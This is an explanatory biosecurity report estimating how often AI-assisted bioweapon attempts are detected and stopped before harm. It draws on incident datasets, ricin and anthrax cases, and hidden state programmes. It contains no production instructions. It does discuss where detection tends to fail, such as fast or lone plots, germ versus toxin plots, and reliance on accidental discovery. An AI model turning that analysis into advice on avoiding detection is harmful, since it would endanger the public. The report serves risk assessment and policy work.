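# How Often AI-Assisted Bioweapon Attempts Would Be Detected Before Harm, and How Uncertain the Estimates Are

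## What counts as detecting a bioweapon attempt before harm?

Biological weapons are germs, or poisons that living things produce, that someone uses to hurt people. Most states have renounced them under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, and terrorists have seldom managed to use them. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, call such use extremely rare in history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, puts the number of attacks at fewer than a couple of dozen, ever, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

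AI companies now test whether their models could help someone develop a bioweapon. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) points out that a test result doesn't establish how much danger a model adds. That depends partly on how often police, suppliers, colleagues or relatives notice a plot and stop it in time. The share of attempts stopped this way is the detection rate, written *d*. Nobody can measure it directly, because people who plan such attacks hide them. The rate also depends on how it is defined, since "stopped before anyone is hurt" can mean several things and each meaning gives a different number.

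### The stages of an attempt

In outline, a biological attack has five stages. Someone forms the intent to hurt people, acquires material and equipment, produces the agent in a usable form, and releases it. Some time later, the first person falls ill. Real plots can skip a stage (someone who steals a finished agent doesn't need to produce it), but this order is good enough for counting.

From here on, *attempt* means a sustained effort, beyond talking or reading, to obtain, make or use a biological agent to harm people. Toxins such as ricin, a poison found in castor beans, count as biological agents. Someone who only rants about plague online or asks a chatbot about it has not made an attempt. Counting such people would make the total far larger, and the detection rate would mostly reflect how governments police speech.

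*Detection* means that someone who can act on an attempt learns of it. *Interdiction* means that outside action, such as an arrest or a seizure, ends the attempt. If police receive a good tip but file it away, they have detected the plot without interdicting it. Despite its name, the detection rate, *d*, also requires interdiction. It is the share of attempts that someone detects and stops before anyone is harmed. The pass-through rate is 1 − *d*.

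Under this definition, harm starts with the first illness. This matters more for germs than for bombs because an infection takes time to develop, and doctors who learn of a release quickly enough can sometimes treat people before they get sick. Containing an outbreak after ten cases may save many lives, but it does not add to *d* because harm has already begun.

Even with suspects in custody, it can be hard to say how far an attempt had gone. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat, acting on a tip-off, arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing ricin for an attack. The tip-off was the detection and the arrest was the interdiction. If the allegations hold up, outsiders stopped this attempt well before release. But according to The Federal's *Ricin terror plot*, investigators were still trying to work out whether he had made any ricin, so anyone estimating how often attempts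 are stopped before a toxin exists would not know how to classify the case.

### Four ways an attempt can end

Outsiders stop some bioweapon attempts. Others fail, or the attackers give up, without any outsider noticing; these are *silent failures*. Some attackers release an agent but harm nobody, because it doesn't work or doesn't reach anyone. Other attacks make people ill or kill them. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people.

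The table sorts a hundred attempts into these outcomes and splits the stopped ones by stage. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| How the attempt ends | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Outsiders stop it during acquisition | 20 |
| Outsiders stop it during production | 12 |
| Outsiders stop it after production, before release | 4 |
| Outsiders act after release, before anyone falls ill | 2 |
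| Silent failure | 50 |
| Carried out without casualties | 8 |
| Carried out with casualties | 4 |

The share of these hundred attempts that outsiders stop depends on the cutoff: 20% before the plotters have what they need, 32% before a usable agent exists, 36% before release, and 38% before anyone falls ill. Leaving out the silent failures, which are almost never recorded, doubles the last figure to 76% (38 of 50). An official could also truthfully say that 96% of attempts hurt no one.

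Of these figures, the 96% is the least informative about detection. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. The explanation given with the count is that the perpetrators generally made poor material, so police can't be credited with preventing mass casualties in every case.

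The gap between 38% and 76% is harder to deal with, because its size depends on how many attempts fail undetected. Lentzos and colleagues argue that the skill to handle living organisms is a bigger barrier than obtaining them, and that would-be weapon makers face a long period of trial and error. If so, many attempts should fail on their own. Each undetected failure lowers *d*, measured over all attempts, without making anybody less safe.

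The line between "stopped" and "failed" is also sometimes unclear. A supplier who turns a customer away over missing paperwork may end an attempt without suspecting one. Because nobody has learned of the plot, it counts as a silent failure, so *d* excludes some of the protection that ordinary rules provide.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster chooses as relevant. Forecasters start from the base rate and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the case in front of them. Someone wondering whether a kitchen renovation will run late could use the neighbours' kitchen renovations as the reference class. The share of those that ran late is the base rate, and it would probably be a better guide than the builder's schedule.

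Much of the argument about bioweapon attempts is over which past cases to compare them with. Past biological plots are the closest match, but there are very few. Bomb and gun plots are far more numerous, but the plotters buy different things from different people and need different skills. Secret state programmes employed trained scientists and had a government helping to hide them. Because direct precedents are scarce, Righetti borrows reference classes from other fields for some of the events in question. That seems hard to avoid, though it shifts the dispute from the rate itself to whether the borrowed cases are similar in the ways that matter.

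Batalis contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where analysts can study a huge sample of both successful and failed attacks. Her biological sample has only a couple of dozen cases, and because all of them are attacks, it omits the attempts that outsiders interrupted. Even a complete list of attacks would omit those attempts, so it could not yield a detection rate.

### From a detection rate to expected harm

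The detection rate matters because it is one of four factors in a simple identity:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of technical success × (1 − *d*) × harm if it succeeds**

Expected harm is the average of the possible amounts of harm, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there are 20 attempts in a decade, each has a 5% chance of working if nobody intervenes, outsiders stop 90% of them, and each one that works harms 1,000 people. Then expected harm is 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 people a decade.

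Raising the detection rate *d* from 90% to 95% halves expected harm, from 100 to 50. The same five-point increase from 10% to 15% reduces it by only about 6%, from 900 to 850.

The two improvements are equal in absolute terms, since both spare 50 people. The difference in proportion matters when another factor changes. If AI doubles the chance of technical success, the pass-through rate has to halve to keep expected harm the same. A country that already stops 90% of attempts would then need to stop another 5 percentage points, while a country that stops 10% would need another 45.

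A five-point error in the detection rate matters more when the rate is high. A planner who believes the rate is 95% when it is really 90% underestimates the harm by half, while one who believes it is 15% when it is really 10% underestimates the harm by about 6%. With so few cases, a single doubtful one can cause an error of this size. In a record of twenty attempts, moving one from "stopped" to "not stopped" lowers the rate by five points, which doubles the estimated harm if the rate was 95%.

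The multiplication is also correct only if the chance of technical success is the chance among attempts that outsiders fail to stop, and those may not be typical. Suppose ten of a hundred attempts would work if left alone, and outsiders stop eighty of the hundred. If they stop attempts at random, about two of the ten dangerous ones get through. If they stop only attempts that would have failed anyway, all ten get through. The detection rate is 80% in both cases, but the harm differs by a factor of five. The second case is plausible because a careless plotter might well be bad at both biology and secrecy.

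Righetti uses a longer chain of the same kind, with six parameters, to model one scenario in which a lone individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, with a 90% credible interval of 100,000 to 10 million, the range Righetti thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, so doubt about *d* is only one source of doubt about the total, and sometimes not the largest. Writing down the factors also does not make people agree on them. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models.

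### What "AI-assisted" covers

An attempt is AI-assisted if a person used an AI system in it. The most familiar help is advice from chatbots, which gather scattered knowledge, explain it and help with problems as they come up. AI can also help plan the logistics of an operation. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that this operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side.

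Biological design tools are specialised programs that, for example, predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. They are difficult for outsiders to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and understood little of the results. The host of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US research organisation RAND, mentions an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

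These categories are starting to merge. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, can run specialised tools for a user and put the output into plain language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss if they evaluated each part alone.

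Under this definition, an attempt can be AI-assisted even if the AI made no difference. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using an AI system rather than existing tools. A plotter who asks a chatbot for something he could have found in any library book has made an AI-assisted attempt with no uplift. As chatbot use becomes routine, the label will probably fit most plots of every kind. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a teenager in Montreal whom police suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

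An AI system that started a weapons project by itself would be a separate case. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that this has happened.

As of late 2026, AI help has not demonstrably mattered in any publicly known biological attempt by people. The Gujarat case comes closest. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report relaying *The Guardian*, says that the doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look up how to produce ricin, and that it is unclear whether the answers contributed anything. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged three men, alleging that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory under the direction of Islamic State handlers, as Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*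 reported. A special court refused the doctor bail in August 2026, according to Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*, a Gujarati-language news report. If the allegations are true, this was an AI-assisted attempt that outsiders detected and stopped before harm, though the uplift from AI is unknown and may have been nil.

The other candidates come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists whose accounts the company banned. Anthropic said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm, or show that anyone would ever use the capability to build a weapon.

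Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, was less inclined to wait for proof. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he cited continuing Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons work and called for restricting such models to trusted researchers. That may be sound policy, but it does not settle how to count the five cases. For now they belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of *d*, because an attempt requires an aim to harm people, which nobody has established here, and a ban cuts off access to one company's model without necessarily ending the work.

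## How were past biological plots by groups and individuals discovered?

There are too few AI-assisted cases to show how often they are detected, so the evidence has to come from biological plots in general. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a working paper from the US National Defense University, dates the first systematic unclassified attempt to list bioterrorism incidents to 1995. The counts that Carus and others have published since then cover people who acquired an agent or attacked with one, but none measures how often plots were detected.

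### What the datasets count

Carus kept revising his paper until 2001, by which time he had looked into 269 allegations from the twentieth century. His rules let in a lot. A case qualified if a terrorist, a criminal or a state's covert operative had used a biological agent, acquired or tried to acquire one, threatened to use one, or merely expressed an interest. It could have happened anywhere, and the target could be people, animals, crops or food. He excluded acts of war between states, suicides, and people who passed on their own infections. Leaving aside the covert state operations, he could confirm 180 cases:

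| What the perpetrators did | Terrorist | Criminal | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

The figures Righetti takes from Carus come from the terrorist column. Without the threats and hoaxes, 14 cases remain, and the group acquired an agent in 8 of them (57%). That percentage covers only groups that were eventually discovered, and it doesn't show whether they were discovered before or after an attack. Carus adds that even in some confirmed cases, nobody can tell how serious the group's interest was.

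About three quarters of the confirmed cases are threats or hoaxes, which are easy to discover because the sender wants to frighten someone. Carus found that people who claimed to have a biological agent almost never did, and he knew of only one clear case in which people who had one said so.

In November 2026, for example, US authorities charged an Oklahoma City man over letters containing white powder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026), investigators linked more than 700 mailings to the same sender, and the powder they had tested was yeast or flour. The letters prompted evacuations of election offices in two states, but they do not count as an attempt under the definition used here, so catching the sender does not add to *d*.

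START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, has a larger and newer collection of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots. It includes only ideologically motivated cases that researchers could find in open sources, according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*. The event database has grown to 593 entries from 1990 to 2024, according to START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*. Righetti used a version with 581. Plotters sought a biological agent in 130 of those 581 entries and acquired one in 26 of the 130, or 20%. Lone individuals acquired one in 10 of 48 cases, or 21%.

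This database also has a low threshold for inclusion. According to an article in War on the Rocks that maps START's data, "plot or pursuit" covers everything from a group discussing the possibility to a failed attempt at acquisition. Some of the 130 may therefore be discussions rather than attempts.

The 104 entries in which nobody acquired anything matter most for estimating detection. Police may have arrested those plotters, or the plotters may have lost interest and come to notice years later. Depending on how many of the 104 cases arrests explain, outsiders stopped between 0% and 80% of the plots before acquisition, and the acquisition count can't narrow that range. Righetti also warns that such databases probably contain too many successes, since a successful acquisition is easier to observe than a failed one.

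The gap between 57% and 20% may reflect differences in evidence and coverage rather than a decline in plotters' capability. Carus examined 54 terrorist allegations and could substantiate only half, and a plan that no one acted on leaves less evidence than a vial of agent. START's event database also excludes criminals with no ideological motive, who account for 16 of the 21 confirmed uses on Carus's list. START's *Foundational Datasets* describes a prototype database of such criminals that its researchers have since built.

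For attacks alone, *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity technologies, reports 33 by terrorists between 1970 and 2019. The number probably comes from Tin and colleagues' 2022 study of the Global Terrorism Database, another START product. It is higher than Batalis's "couple of dozen" for all of history, so people who count attacks evidently define them differently.

The totals also change as research continues. Carus initially dated 3 of 12 terrorist cases to the 1990s, but his 2001 revision dated 19 of 27 to that decade. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) still found numerous gaps in the record and concluded that some supposed uses of biological weapons never took place or rest on poor evidence. Both the gaps and the doubtful cases would affect a detection rate calculated from these lists.

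### Ten cases

Unlike the totals, individual cases show who noticed a plot and what they noticed. The ten cases below are reasonably well documented, and seven are American. They can't show how often plots are discovered, because they aren't a random sample.

| Case | What brought it to light | Had anyone been harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee food poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | Former cult members informed, a year later | Yes, about 751 people fell ill |
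| Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, Japan, 1990s | Police investigated after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway | Not by a biological agent, as far as anyone knows |
| Anthrax letters, US, 2001 | People fell ill | Yes, five died |
| Ricin in a Las Vegas hotel room, 2008 | The occupant went to hospital with breathing trouble | Possibly the occupant himself |
| Ricin in an Ohio house, 2011 | A coffee can turned up after foreclosure, ten years after the owner made the poison | None known |
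| Ricin letters to President Obama and others, US, 2013 | Mail screening caught two of the three letters | None known |
| Cologne ricin plot, Germany, 2018 | Reportedly a tip from a foreign intelligence service | No |
| Reedley laboratory, California, 2023 | A building-code violation | None known |
| Gujarat ricin case, India, 2025 | A tip-off to police | No |
| East Cleveland ricin case, Ohio, 2026 | A neighbour reported gunshots, and the suspect then mentioned ricin | None known |

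Three of the ten cases may not have been attempts. Nobody has shown that the Reedley laboratory was part of a plan to hurt people, or that the man in East Cleveland meant to use his ricin on anyone else. The Las Vegas man pleaded guilty to possessing a toxin and unregistered firearms, but those offenses don't show what he intended.

Of the other seven cases, outsiders clearly stopped Cologne and, if the allegations are true, Gujarat before anyone was hurt. The Ohio ricin and the 2013 letters could be counted either way. In Ohio the authorities seized a real poison, but its maker had apparently left it in a can for a decade. In 2013 screeners caught two letters and missed the third. Depending on how one counts these two cases, outsiders stopped between two and four of the seven, or 29% to 57%.

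### Found by accident

In four of the ten cases, the first person to raise an alarm was dealing with something other than the plot. In the most recent, in East Cleveland, a neighbour called the emergency number on 19 September 2026 to report about a dozen gunshots in an apartment building. News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case* reports that officers found nobody shot, but a man came out of his apartment with a blade and a standoff began. After they got him out and took him to hospital, he told an officer that he was making ricin in his refrigerator, and the substance tested positive.

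The man had been convicted of trying to blow up a bridge in 2012 and was on federal supervised release, but the local police commander said his officers had known nothing about him. A grand jury has since indicted him on two counts, one under the biological weapons law and one for possessing a toxin while barred from doing so, according to *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026). It remains unclear why he wanted the ricin, though the commander said the man had apparently claimed to be consuming it himself.

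In the earlier Ohio case, the coffee can turned up in a foreclosed house. According to CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026), the owner first told the FBI that it held ant poison, then admitted that it held ricin he had made ten years before. A court later convicted him of possessing ricin for use as a weapon. If the bank had not taken the house, the case would probably have remained a silent failure that no one else knew about. Instead it is recorded as an arrest and a conviction, so anyone counting prosecutions could easily group it with the Cologne case as a plot that the authorities foiled.

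The Las Vegas case shows how much detection can depend on people close to a plotter. The occupant of the hotel room went to hospital on 14 February 2008, and the ricin was discovered later that month. Investigators believed that he had made it in his cousin's basement in Utah. The cousin, who was outside the plot, knew about the ricin well before the authorities did, and received two years' probation and a $500 fine for not reporting it.

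The illegal biological laboratory in Reedley is relevant here, although it is not a known bioweapon attempt. Righetti mentions it because officials discovered it through a breach of building regulations, without having known that there was a laboratory on the premises. It is somewhat reassuring that ordinary inspections can find things nobody was looking for. But the case is a poor basis for confidence, because officials would presumably have had no reason to visit a laboratory that followed the building code.

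The longer someone keeps a poison at home, the more likely it is that a foreclosure, a medical emergency or a quarrel with the neighbours will expose it. A person who makes an agent and uses it within weeks leaves much less time for such an accident. If accidental discovery makes up a large part of *d*, *d* should be lower for fast plots than for slow ones.

### Tip-offs and screening

The tip-off cases look more like the system working as intended, though the details are unclear. In the Gujarat case, The Federal dates the doctor's arrest to 7 November 2025 and does not name the source of the tip-off. In Hindustan Times' simpler account, officers caught him at a toll plaza with illegal weapons and four litres of castor oil in his car. The newspaper's *Bioterror conspiracy case* dates the arrests of all three suspects to 9 November.

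These accounts don't necessarily conflict, but they don't establish what the tip was about. Police said the doctor had come to Gujarat for a consignment of guns. If the informant knew only about the guns, police found the ricin only because they were pursuing the weapons, and a plotter with no interest in firearms might not have been stopped. If the informant knew about the poison, the case is better evidence that police can detect the biological part of a plot directly.

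The timing is clearer. Police said that the doctor had surveyed crowded places in three cities over six months, and that the suspects' call records pointed to nearly a year of reconnaissance. Data from his phone then led officers to the other two men. If that account is right, the alleged plot ran for many months before anyone intervened, and one arrest then exposed the rest of it. Police have more chances to discover a plot this way when it involves a group than when one person works alone.

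Whether this counts as a foiled attempt still depends on the trial. Chavda reports that the court, in refusing bail before any verdict, reasoned that a doctor must have known how serious ricin is, and that his home laboratory and illegal pistol showed ill intent.

The Cologne suspect had got further. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper that also surveys later plots, reports that the authorities arrested him after he had produced significant amounts of ricin, which he meant to disperse. Outsiders stopped this attempt between the production and release stages. The reported role of a foreign service suggests that a country's detection rate can depend partly on what its allies monitor.

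Mail screening is the only routine check in the table that exists to find dangerous substances, and it happens only after the sender has posted the letter. In April 2013, screening at off-site mail facilities caught the letters to President Obama and Senator Roger Wicker. The third letter reached its target, a state judge in Mississippi, according to Reuters' *Mississippi man linked to ricin letters charged with biological weapons use*. The most prominent targets had the best protection, so a detection rate based on letters to presidents would be too high for letters to anyone else.

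Finding the letters also did not immediately identify the sender. Federal agents first charged the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the case after a search of his home found nothing incriminating, and the second suspect's name first came up when the first man's lawyer suggested that somebody had framed her client. For about ten days after the authorities detected the attack, the person they would later charge was still free. Whether this counts as interdiction depends on whether the term refers to stopping the letters or stopping the person who might send more.

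Some detected attempts may never become public. CNN's timeline includes a ricin letter to the White House that authorities intercepted in November 2003. Law enforcement sources disclosed it only in February 2004, the day after ricin turned up in a senator's mailroom. Without the second discovery, the public might have learned of the first much later. Such secrecy hides detected attempts, which makes *d* look lower than it is. Unrecorded silent failures make it look higher, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

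### Found after people were hurt

The Rajneeshees were a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon. In September 1984, members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to keep local people from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill, and around 45 went to hospital. Health officials could not miss an outbreak of that size, and they investigated it intensively.

Health officials detected the outbreak but did not recognize it as an attack. Carus recounts that an Oregon state official blamed unsanitary practices by restaurant workers and dismissed allegations of deliberate contamination. Credible evidence of an attack emerged only a year later, when the perpetrators fell out, the cult collapsed, and investigators found informers among its former members. The first official account did not appear until 1997.

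Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to spread biological agents. According to Carus, there is no evidence that the Japanese authorities knew of the cult's interest in biological agents before the subway attack. US intelligence was also unaware of it, even though the cult was openly hostile to the United States and accused it of waging chemical and biological warfare on the cult's members. Neither the CIA nor the FBI seems to have thought that tracking such groups was its job.

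As far as anyone knows, Aum's biological attacks harmed nobody. They were discovered because the cult later hurt people with sarin. If it had disbanded in 1994, its germ programme might be missing from every dataset described above. Aum is therefore one of the few known cases in which biological attacks failed without outsiders noticing at the time, even though it was a rich organisation with trained scientists.

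The anthrax letters of 2001 were discovered when people fell ill, and the attack then puzzled investigators for years. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts it as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Based on interviews with experienced biosecurity practitioners, Olvera argues that such attacks are rare because biological weapons are difficult to make and worse than bombs or guns for almost any purpose. If so, the low death toll, like the absence of mass casualties from ricin, is weak evidence about *d*.

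In all three of the table's attempts that involved living germs, outsiders learned of the plot only after an attack had hurt people. The attempts they caught earlier all involved ricin, which does not spread from person to person. At least one germ plot outside the table was also caught before an attack. In the 1970s two men formed a group called R.I.S.E. to kill most of the human race, and Chicago police arrested the ringleaders when, in Carus's judgement, the group was on the verge of spreading several biological agents. Four cases are too few to show that germ plots are harder to detect. But Righetti's epidemic scenario concerns viruses, and none of the plotters in the table is known to have made one. The ricin arrests are therefore weaker evidence about that scenario than one would expect from their number.

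Carus thought intelligence and law enforcement agencies were unlikely to learn that a particular terrorist group was interested in biological weapons. But he argued that a group working without outside help would probably start with small attacks, so health officials watching for unusual outbreaks, together with alert police, could catch it before it could kill on a large scale.

The Oregon investigation weakens that hope, since officials there had 751 patients and still reached the wrong conclusion. Disease surveillance may well be better now. A larger problem is that Carus's argument assumes a small first attack stays small. This is true of ricin in an envelope or salmonella on a salad bar, where the number of victims depends mostly on how much the attacker spreads, but it may not hold for a virus that passes from person to person.

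## How long have states hidden biological weapons programmes?

Plots by groups and individuals reveal little about how well a competent biological weapons programme can be hidden, because few of the plotters built one. Several governments did. The Soviet Union had a military centre near Moscow for studying viruses and turning them into weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

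Three secret programmes have reasonably clear dates. The table counts the Soviet programme from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect and the Soviet Union joined it, although Soviet work on such weapons began decades earlier.

| Programme | Start | Outsiders suspected it | Publicly confirmed | Years from start to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, in breach of the treaty | 1975 | By 1980 | 1992 | 17 |
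| Iraq | Mid-1980s | Before the 1991 Gulf War | 1995 | About 10 |
| South Africa | 1981 | By 1994 | 1998 | 17 |

### The Soviet Union

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biological facility, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected an accident at the facility and raised the matter publicly in 1980, but they couldn't inspect the site. Contaminated meat can cause anthrax, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, a team led by Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published evidence that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

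According to the State Department, the United States first formally reported Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984. It had no inside witness at the time. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a huge programme. Ken Alibek, a more senior official in the same programme, left for the United States in 1992. In April of that year, Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed.

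By most accounts, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. No senior defector reached the West until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, even though a staff that large contains many potential defectors and should make a programme easier to expose.

For the last 12 of the 17 years in the table, Western governments had strong suspicions but did not stop the work, so this was at best detection without interdiction. People in Sverdlovsk had already died, though from an accident and not an attack.

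### Iraq before 1991

US intelligence knew before the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was working on biological weapons, but badly underestimated the scale. The best account is Robb, Silberman and colleagues' *Case Study* (2005), in which their presidential commission reviewed US intelligence on Iraq. Before the war, US agencies thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later declared 30,165 litres, about thirty times as much, and said that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with some of it.

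Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons only after four years of UN inspections. In early 1995, inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its small civilian industry could use. That August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons industry, defected. Iraq then made the admission and released a large cache of documents.

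By that time, most of the weapons were probably gone. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the first inspections had been more intrusive than Saddam expected, and that in 1991 he had ordered Kamil to destroy the stocks so that nobody would find them. If so, the inspections led Iraq to destroy the weapons four years before inspectors could prove they had existed. Counting only what inspectors find would leave out this success.

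It was also a partial success. Iraq kept its production plant at Al-Hakam until inspectors oversaw its destruction in 1996. By then, a team with legal authority to search the country had been working there for about five years. Few police forces looking for a private plotter would have such powers, and they would have a much smaller target to find.

### South Africa's Project Coast

Project Coast, the secret chemical and biological programme of South Africa's apartheid government, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. US and British diplomats privately challenged the government about it in 1994, when it had already largely wound the programme down.

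The public learned the details later, partly by luck. In January 1997, police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling ecstasy, and the investigation uncovered trunks of documents about the project. The next year, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined crimes of the apartheid era, questioned scientists in public and heard about poisons intended for assassinations.

The arrest resembles the accidental discoveries of ricin described earlier, but it came too late to stop Coast, which had already ended because South African politics changed.

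### The false alarm of 2002–03

All three cases involve programmes that existed. To judge how well intelligence agencies detect programmes, we also need to know how often they report ones that don't exist, because an agency that accused every country would never miss a programme, but its accusations would be useless.

When secret programmes are rare, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can make most accusations wrong. Suppose that 5 of 190 countries have secret programmes, and that an agency correctly identifies 4 of the 5. If it also wrongly accuses 5% of the other 185, it makes about 9 false accusations. Its detection rate is 80%, but only 4 of its roughly 13 accusations are right. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true false-alarm rate, but one false accusation is exceptionally well documented.

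In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpile and no sign of the mobile weapons laboratories that had most alarmed the agencies. It concluded that two trailers, which the CIA had initially presented as probable weapons plants, almost certainly made hydrogen.

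The laboratory story came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units and that three had begun producing agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but refused the Americans regular access to him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports without trying to establish whether he was reliable, because it thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts mostly checked whether his story was technically plausible, and found that it was.

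A second foreign service warned the CIA in April 2002 that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures also cast doubt on his account, showing a wall across the route he said the trailers took. After the war, investigators found that he had been out of Iraq at times when he claimed to have done weapons work there, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported.

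Policymakers thought the evidence was broader than it was. The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but nearly all the evidence came from one, Curveball. The others had supplied only one report each. One of them was a defector whom the Pentagon had already declared a fabricator, and his claim stayed in circulation because nobody withdrew the original report. Another took back his story in 2003. An outsider who counted sources would also have overestimated the evidence.

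The commission traced part of the error to the earlier mistake in the other direction. Analysts had learned in the 1990s that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, and they didn't want to be fooled again. Their reasonable suspicion that Iraq still had some hardened over time until they were effectively asking for proof that it had none. They suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive satellites. A CIA memorandum argued that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors showed that the laboratories were well hidden.

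By that reasoning, failing to find a laboratory confirmed the theory, just as finding one would have. Any estimate of undetected bioweapon plots could have the same problem. A lack of evidence may mean that a plot was well hidden, but it must count at least a little against the plot's existence, or no amount of searching could ever lower the estimate.

Intelligence agencies that demand less evidence tend to miss fewer programmes but raise more false alarms. The commission thought, however, that better work would have made the agencies less wrong on the same evidence, especially if they had vetted Curveball and been frank about how much depended on him. It also thought that some uncertainty was unavoidable, because only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, and even a spy among them would not have removed every doubt.

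The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But according to the Los Angeles Times, it also reported that CIA analysts who argued that the agency should admit the error lost their positions. An organisation that punishes people for admitting false alarms will probably keep poor records of those alarms.

Even the commission may have repeated a mistaken claim. Its report stated that US analysts had replicated the mobile laboratory design. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, looked into this and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up; apparently there were only drawings.

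### Cases that remain open

Several current accusations have not been settled by a confession or a search. In its 2025 report, which covers 2024, the State Department judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes and were violating the treaty. It thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. If that is right, the programme continued after Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

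The department was less certain about China and Iran. It believed that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but couldn't tell whether China had eliminated it. If the programme existed, China kept it secret for about four decades before US reports first raised concerns in 1993, and has never declared it. On Iran, the department said it had difficulty distinguishing permitted health and defence research from prohibited work.

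These are one government's judgements, based partly on unpublished intelligence, and the error over Iraq is a reason not to treat them as confirmed. Russia rejects them, and its foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as lacking "any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In April 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused NATO countries of breaching the treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world, but offered no documented proof, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted.

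No international inspection body can settle such disputes, because the treaty has no binding verification system. Member states are supposed to exchange information about their biological activities every year, but just over 110 of the 186 members did so in 2024. The treaty's working group still had "compliance and verification" on its agenda in August 2025, 50 years after the treaty took force, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

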